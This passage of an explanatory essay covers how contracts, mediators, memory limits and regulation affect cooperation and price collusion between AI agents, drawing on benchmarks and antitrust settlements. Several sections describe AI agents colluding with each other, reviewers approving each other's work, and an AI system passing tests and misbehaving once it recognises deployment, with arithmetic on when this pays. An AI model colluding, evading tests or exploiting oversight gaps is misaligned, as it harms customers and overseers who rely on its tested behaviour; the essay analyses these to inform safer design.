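An outsider can also change the payoffs, for example by enforcing a contract. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. A lone defector then keeps 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 3 points whatever the other player does, while defecting earns at most 2.

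A *mediator* announces its plan in advance, then chooses for the players who delegate their decision to it. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B earns 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. This resembles the identical-program rule, but nobody has to read any code because the mediator only needs to know who has delegated.

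The buyer of the missing parts could use the same idea. If an escrow service holds the payment and releases 10 for each part that arrives, the seller earns 240 by shipping 80 parts and 300 by shipping all 100. The buyer's agent can then forget every previous order. But this moves the job of monitoring from the agent to the escrow service, which has to count the parts.

Outside enforcement can also support collusion. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of promises to match a competitor's price. In the market where two shops earn 120 each at a price of 4, a shop that undercuts at 2.50 normally earns 150, but only 75 if its rival automatically matches the lower price. A promise that sounds good for customers can therefore keep prices high, without either shop needing to remember the other's past prices.

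### How well do language models use these mechanisms?

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark tested mediators and contracts as well as repeated play and changing partners. It used six model set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game, with every possible combination of models playing each game three times. The models were prompted to maximise their own points.

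For mediators and contracts, each agent first wrote a proposal. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of and played under the winning one, though they could reject the winning contract or choose not to delegate to the winning mediator.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The scores put universal defection at 0 and universal cooperation at 1:

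| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partners, last three rounds visible | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners every round, their own past games visible | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners every round, their earlier partners' games also visible | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

So agents that remembered nothing from earlier games did at least as well with a contract or mediator as agents that could see three rounds with a fixed partner. But scores vary a lot between games, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Changing partners led to a large drop, of 45 per cent with the simpler record and 61 per cent with the fuller one. In the prisoner's dilemma, varying the visible record between two and four rounds made little difference with fixed partners, but with changing partners,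 agents cooperated more when the record was shorter.

Contracts and mediators worked well partly because one good proposal was enough, and there was usually at least one that every player approved. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, only 50 to 67 per cent of the contracts proposed by most models would have done so. GPT-4o often failed to delegate even when that was clearly its best option, and it scored only 0.24 with mediators.

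These results probably overstate how well contracts would work in practice, because the software made every payment automatically and always had an accurate record of what each player had done. A real contract between two companies' agents would need a court or a payment service that could find out what each agent had done. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use such mechanisms to collude at others' expense.

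### Agents that cooperate with everyone

A model trained to cooperate unconditionally needs no record, code or contract to do so. But this isn't reciprocity, because the model cooperates however others behave, and so gives them no reason to be honest.

In CoopEval's single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time when there were two players, unlike the newer models. Its average score was −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, while the other models scored between 0.09 and 0.14, largely by taking advantage of its cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to higher-scoring models, the more cooperative ones disappeared.

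A disposition to avoid price cuts could support collusion only among agents that all have it. Two such sellers would keep prices high, but a third without the disposition could undercut them every day and they would not respond.

### Playing against a copy

Two copies of a model, A and B, will tend to make the same choice when given the same prompt. If A knows that B will always choose as it does, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so A seems to have a good reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about this argument. Under causal decision theory, A should defect, because its choice is evidence of what B will do but doesn't cause it.

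Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the argument to players who are merely similar. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and A believes that if it switches to defecting, B will switch too with probability b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A should keep cooperating if

3 ≥ 5(1 − b) + b, that is, if b ≥ 1/2.

This is the grim-trigger condition with b in place of δ. Under grim trigger, the other player defects because it has seen a defection, whereas here B never learns what A did.

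In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was to them. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, switching completely to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its rate fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

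Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the similarity score even when the prompt said that it compared random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified these scores as noise, but still cooperated 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100. A cheat may therefore only need to claim a high similarity score and then defect. The victim cannot respond, because its cooperation depends on the score and not on what the cheat does.

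Similarity scores can mislead even when no one has falsified them. In one case, the score measured how often the models gave the same answers on a test of expert knowledge, and their answers differed so much that they almost always defected. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged their similarity themselves, they rated themselves as far more alike and recovered about 62 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation.

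Real counterparts are also rarely exact copies. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may both run on Claude, but the buyer's agent is told to pay less and the seller's to charge more. The agents of two competing sellers are more likely to have nearly identical instructions. Similarity could therefore support collusion between sellers more easily than honest dealing between a seller and its customers.

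## Should designers and regulators limit what agents remember?

Limits on memory can stop agents from punishing a rival that undercuts a collusive price, but also from punishing a supplier that breaks a promise. Some limits prevent one kind of punishment much more than the other.

### Services that end with the task

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that developers offer advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than as a single agent with lasting goals. He later argued that highly capable systems could check one another's work without colluding, provided they differ and have few ways to coordinate.

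Stateless sessions suit this design well. If an operator starts a new session for each review and discards it afterwards, two reviewers have no time to develop a habit of approving each other's work. Cahyono's memory wipes ended that kind of collusion, but it could return within five episodes while the rewards continued. An operator would therefore have to wipe the agents after every task, because the effect of a single wipe after somebody notices a problem may not last.

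The tasks also have to be short. A negotiation over 200 rounds may count as one task, but it gives the agents the history they need for grim trigger. Copies of the same model may still choose alike without any history, which is a reason to use different models as well.

### Separate, delete or summarise

Suppose two competing shops use the same company's pricing assistant. If they share a memory store, a note from one shop's chat, such as "will go back to 4 on Monday", could influence the advice to the other. Giving each shop its own memory store prevents this. But each shop's assistant can still record the other's posted prices, and win-stay-lose-shift requires remembering only one past round.

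Deleting records after a fixed period affects slow relationships more than fast ones. If an operator deletes everything after 30 days, a shop that changes its prices daily still has 30 rounds of its rival's prices. But a buyer that receives 80 parts instead of 100 loses its record of the breach before it places its next order a month later. A limit like this could therefore do more damage to honest trade than to price-fixing.

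Summaries can hide who cut a price, though this depends on the number of sellers. A shop that charged 4 and reads that the two sellers' average price was 3.25 can work out that its rival charged 2.50. With twenty sellers, the same price cut lowers the average by only 0.075, which could easily have another cause. Replacing raw records with summaries roughly halved the price index in Bichler and colleagues' experiment, even with two sellers.

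| Limit | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new session for every task | Private agreements and habits that build up over time | Posted prices, public logs, similar choices by similar models |
| Separate memory for each client | Using one client's secrets to set a rival's price | Each agent's own notes on its rivals |
| Deletion after a fixed period | Long punishments and old grudges | Short punishments between sellers that change prices often |
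| Summaries instead of rivals' prices | Identifying a single price cut | Inference from the seller's own sales |
| No confidential data from rivals | Coordination on actual prices and secret discounts | Coordination on advertised prices |

Even an agent with an empty memory can get around nearly all of these limits by reading public prices before it acts. Hiding prices from customers would be a poor solution, because customers need them to find the cheaper shop.

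### What honest users lose

If the buyer's agent forgets every order, the seller can ship 80 parts each month and charge for 100. The buyer loses 200 per order, or 2,400 a year. An agent that remembered the first short delivery and changed suppliers would lose only 200.

Forgetting also makes it harder to repair trust. The seller could make up for its breach by adding 20 free parts to the next order, but an agent that has forgotten the breach can't tell that the parts are compensation and may even report them as a mistake. In a marketplace with permanent ratings, an agent may find the old complaint but have no record that the seller made amends.

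A memory limit that applies only to AI agents would also increase the advantage of people who keep their own records, such as a refund claimant who notes which excuse worked. Ordinary users would have to explain their preferences and unfinished work again in every session.

Designers can avoid some of these drawbacks by limiting which subjects an agent remembers. A shop's assistant could keep its owner's preferences, its suppliers' delivery records and the number of refund claims per customer, but no history of rivals' prices. Claude's memory feature already excludes some kinds of information, but a filter for rivals' prices would be harder to make effective. A note such as "raising prices has worked well since March" contains no rival's price but may still help to sustain a collusive price.

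### A log that the agent cannot read

To review a price that an agent set, an auditor needs the prompt, any retrieved notes, the model version and the output. The agent doesn't need these records in its next session, so a company can keep a complete log for auditors where the agent cannot search it, and give the agent a blank memory or a short summary.

Such a log would be especially useful for auditing language models. Because the model responds to the text in its prompt, an auditor who has that text and access to the same model can change one rival's price in the text from 4 to 2.50 and rerun the model many times. If the agent then sets a much lower price, it probably would have responded to a real price cut the same way. Without the log, the auditor sees only that both shops charged 4.

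The separation can fail if an employee pastes old records into a chat, or if an agent is allowed to search the company's servers. It also conflicts with privacy. A patient who asks a clinic's assistant to forget a diagnosis presumably wants it deleted from the auditor's copy too. A log for auditors would therefore need its own deletion date and limits on who may read it.

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against the American property manager Willow Bridge uses a similar separation. It would bar the company from using or accessing other landlords' confidential data when setting rents, including data the company already holds. It would also require the company to tell the government where any organised sets of such data are, so investigators would know where to find records that the pricing software must not use.

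### Tests that look like the real task

Forgetting can also make tests more reliable. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a principal, such as a company, that wants to give a task to an AI system whose goals may conflict with its own. The principal can't restrict the system's options or punish it, but it can simulate the task and impose imperfect recall so that the system doesn't know whether it is being tested. If the principal commits to a testing procedure in advance, it can screen out a misaligned system during testing and restrain its behaviour.

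A simple example shows why the system might behave the same way in both situations. Suppose it gets 0 points if the principal rejects it. If the principal deploys it, it gets 1 point for behaving well and 6 for misbehaving. The principal runs n tests and deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them. A system that can recognise the real task will pass every test, then misbehave and get 6 points.

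If it can't tell the n + 1 occasions apart, misbehaving on one of them gains 5 points if that occasion is real and loses 1 if it is a test. A system that otherwise behaves well therefore gains nothing on average by misbehaving if

5 × 1/(n + 1) ≤ 1 × n/(n + 1), that is, if n ≥ 5.

Memory would undo this deterrent, because a system that remembered five tests, or had a notes file recording them, would know that the sixth occasion was real. Clues in the task also weaken it. If a detail appears twice as often in real tasks as in tests, deterring a system that notices the detail would take ten tests instead of five.

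The tests can deter the system completely only if it also has something to lose. If good behaviour after deployment is worth nothing to it, it does best to misbehave occasionally at random. With nine tests, it does best to misbehave on one occasion in ten. The tests then catch it 61 per cent of the time, and the chance that it both passes and misbehaves in the real task is about 4 per cent.

This assumes that the principal will reject a system that fails. A company that has spent heavily on training may be tempted to explain the failure away.

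A stateless language model is easy to test in this way because the tester can write the model's entire history into the prompt. An agent with a long notes file is harder to test because the tester has to copy the file, make the test consistent with its contents, and keep any trace of the test out of the version the agent reads later.

### What may rent-setting software know?

American authorities have so far restricted pricing software mainly through court cases about rents. In August 2024, the Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords shared confidential data through the software and used it to align their rents. The alleged coordination differs from collusion between separate agents that watch each other, because the landlords got their recommendations from the same system.

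RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) generally bars the software from using other landlords' confidential data, such as signed rents and occupancy, at *runtime*, when it recommends a rent for a particular property. When RealPage uses such data for *training*, to build or adjust its models, the data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in effect.

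The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on the settlement explains these ages by the length of leases. Twelve months is the most common length, and only about 7 per cent of leases are longer. The settlement treats lease data at least 16 months old as no longer active.

Two exceptions apply at runtime. If a property has neither two years of its own data nor comparable data from the same owner, RealPage can use confidential data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area. It can also make limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024.

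In repeated-game terms, a delay of one year is not much of an obstacle to punishment. Suppose two landlords play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 every month, and each sees the other's move only after 12 months. A landlord that defects earns 5 for a year before the other responds with permanent defection. Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ¹²) + δ¹², that is, if δ¹² ≥ 1/2.

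The yearly discount factor then only has to be 1/2, and most companies are far more patient than that. But the settlement also limits what the software can learn from the old data. RealPage can use other landlords' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after an offer, and its models cannot identify geographic effects more local than a state. These restrictions probably do more than the delay to keep the software from singling out a landlord that cut its rents.

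The software can still use public data at any time, including advertised rents, discounts and vacancies. The definition of public data also covers what a landlord tells anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter. Two landlords who advertise their rents could therefore react to each other's price cuts, although neither would see what the other's tenants actually pay.

Competitors' confidential data may also reach the software through landlords, because the runtime ban has an exception for information about a competitor that a landlord enters itself. RealPage must not train on these entries or pass them to other landlords, but the software could apparently still use them to advise the landlord that entered them. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asks how much of this data RealPage may use at runtime and how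 that fits the settlement's aims. The Department of Justice describes the recommendations as based only on public data and a landlord's own confidential data, a description that doesn't clearly fit the exception.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Strupp (2026) reported in November that a federal court had also approved a settlement with renters (*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

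### Keeping one client's data from another

The government proposed stricter terms for some of the landlords in the case. Willow Bridge manages over 240,000 homes for many different owners, so it could pool competitors' data without any outside software. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the company's own pricing software must not combine confidential data from different owners, even if all are its clients. The ban covers both training and runtime, and it has no exception for old records from other companies.

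This is essentially separate memory for each client. But the proposed judgment lets Willow Bridge use any software that meets the RealPage terms, even where Willow Bridge's own terms are stricter. The company could therefore switch to software trained on old data from competing landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for another property manager, Pinnacle, describes similar rules that the government proposed in September 2026 on pooling data in outside software.

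Both proposals give the government access to the relevant code and to plain-language descriptions of how it works. Inspectors could use these to check what the software takes into account instead of guessing from the rents.

These settlements bind only the companies that sign them. California and New York passed broader laws in 2025. California's law, AB 325, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers software that at least two parties use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. New York's law concerns software that coordinates rents between landlords. Two shops that each wrote their own program and watched the other's posted prices would probably fall outside the California definition, since they don't share an algorithm.

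### Should software be allowed to react to rivals' prices?

A more direct approach is to regulate how software responds to rivals' prices, whether those prices are public or not. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed outlawing pricing algorithms with features that support collusion, such as punishing a rival for a price cut. Authorities could look for these features by giving the program different price histories and observing its response. Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein have proposed restricting algorithms that set prices based on rivals' prices. They argue that such algorithms can raise prices even without collusion. For example, if one shop's software always undercuts the other within seconds, the slower shop gains little from cutting its price and may keep its price high.

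A ban on responding would make price cuts more attractive, because a shop that undercuts its rival would keep the extra customers for longer. But the ban would also stop the rival from matching the lower price, and matching is how competition normally spreads a price cut through the market. Harrington's approach could permit ordinary matching while targeting punishment, but the two can look identical for the first few rounds.

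Neither approach would prevent all high prices. A program can infer a rival's price cut from a drop in its own sales, and two stateless Q-learners can reach high prices without reacting to each other's prices.

### A warning, a penalty and a new competitor

Garra tested three ways to lower prices between two language-model sellers in September 2026. All three left the sellers' records and notes alone.

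In the first version, the sellers' prompt included a warning that somebody was monitoring the market. In another, the software deducted expected damages from each seller's profit. The deduction equaled the seller's accumulated overcharges multiplied by the probability of detection, which rose with the average market price. The sellers were not told the formula and saw only the reduced profit. The last version added a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47, the original competitive price.

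The table gives average prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level, with the number of runs above the competitive level in brackets. Each entry covers seven runs:

| Change | Profit-focused prompt | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 (7) | −0.17 (2) |
| Warning | 0.24 (6) | −0.04 (4) |
| Expected damages | 0.08 (3) | −0.09 (2) |
| Random third seller | −0.37 (0) | −0.57 (0) |

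The warning more than halved the excess under the profit-focused prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Under the other prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it. With so few runs and only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, such small differences may be due to chance.

Expected damages worked better, and the sellers' plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The method follows another of Harrington's ideas, that damages that grow with the overcharge can lower a cartel's price where a fixed fine does not. But Garra's software had the exact competitive and monopoly prices. A real authority would have to estimate them, and if its estimate of the competitive price were too low, it would penalise honest sellers.

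The third seller lowered prices the most, partly because it took customers from the other two. Garra accounts for this by using a lower competitive benchmark of 1.38, and prices still fell below it. Prices that low may not be a sensible target for a regulator. A real market would also need a company willing to sell at random prices.

A differently worded prompt can have a much larger effect than Garra's warning. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices ended 29 per cent below the competitive level, but only 2 per cent below it in a version where the sellers had less data. A company whose agent gave up as much profit as in the first case would probably delete the instruction, and outsiders would not know unless they could inspect the prompt.

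Limiting memory might even make penalties less effective. Garra's sellers could learn about the deduction only from its effect on their past profits, which were in the record they read each round. A seller with no memory of earlier rounds would face the same deduction without finding out that high prices had become less profitable.
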